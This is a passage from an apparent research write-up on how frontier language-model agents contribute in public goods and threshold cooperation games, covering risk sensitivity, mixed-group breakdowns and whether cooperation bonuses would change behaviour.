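The researchers then told the models that only their own final payment mattered. At zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution fell from 20.9 to 0.3 units, while Grok 4.20's hardly changed, at about 37. Under this instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna responded strongly to the size of the risk, contributing 7.7 units at p = 0.1 and 20.1 at p = 0.9. Several models had correctly said which strategy paid more at each risk level, yet kept contributing the same amount.

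A bonus like GCC would probably have little effect on such agents, because it works by changing which action earns the higher reward. They may cooperate out of habit without it, but that cooperation can break down in mixed groups. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target. When one Qwen3-235B agent replaced a Gemini agent, only 11 of 30 groups reached it, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round and the others had contributed nothing extra to cover the shortfall.

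Models of large populations often assume that behaviour changes gradually as rewards or controls become stronger. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports a more direct, pre-registered test of this assumption, in which none of the language-model populations changed gradually. A designer therefore can't assume that a slightly larger bonus will produce slightly more cooperation.

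No language model in these experiments receives a bonus that depends on the cooperation rate. A direct test could use the five-player public goods game at r = 4 and separately vary whether the prompt states the cooperation rate and whether that rate changes the payoffs.
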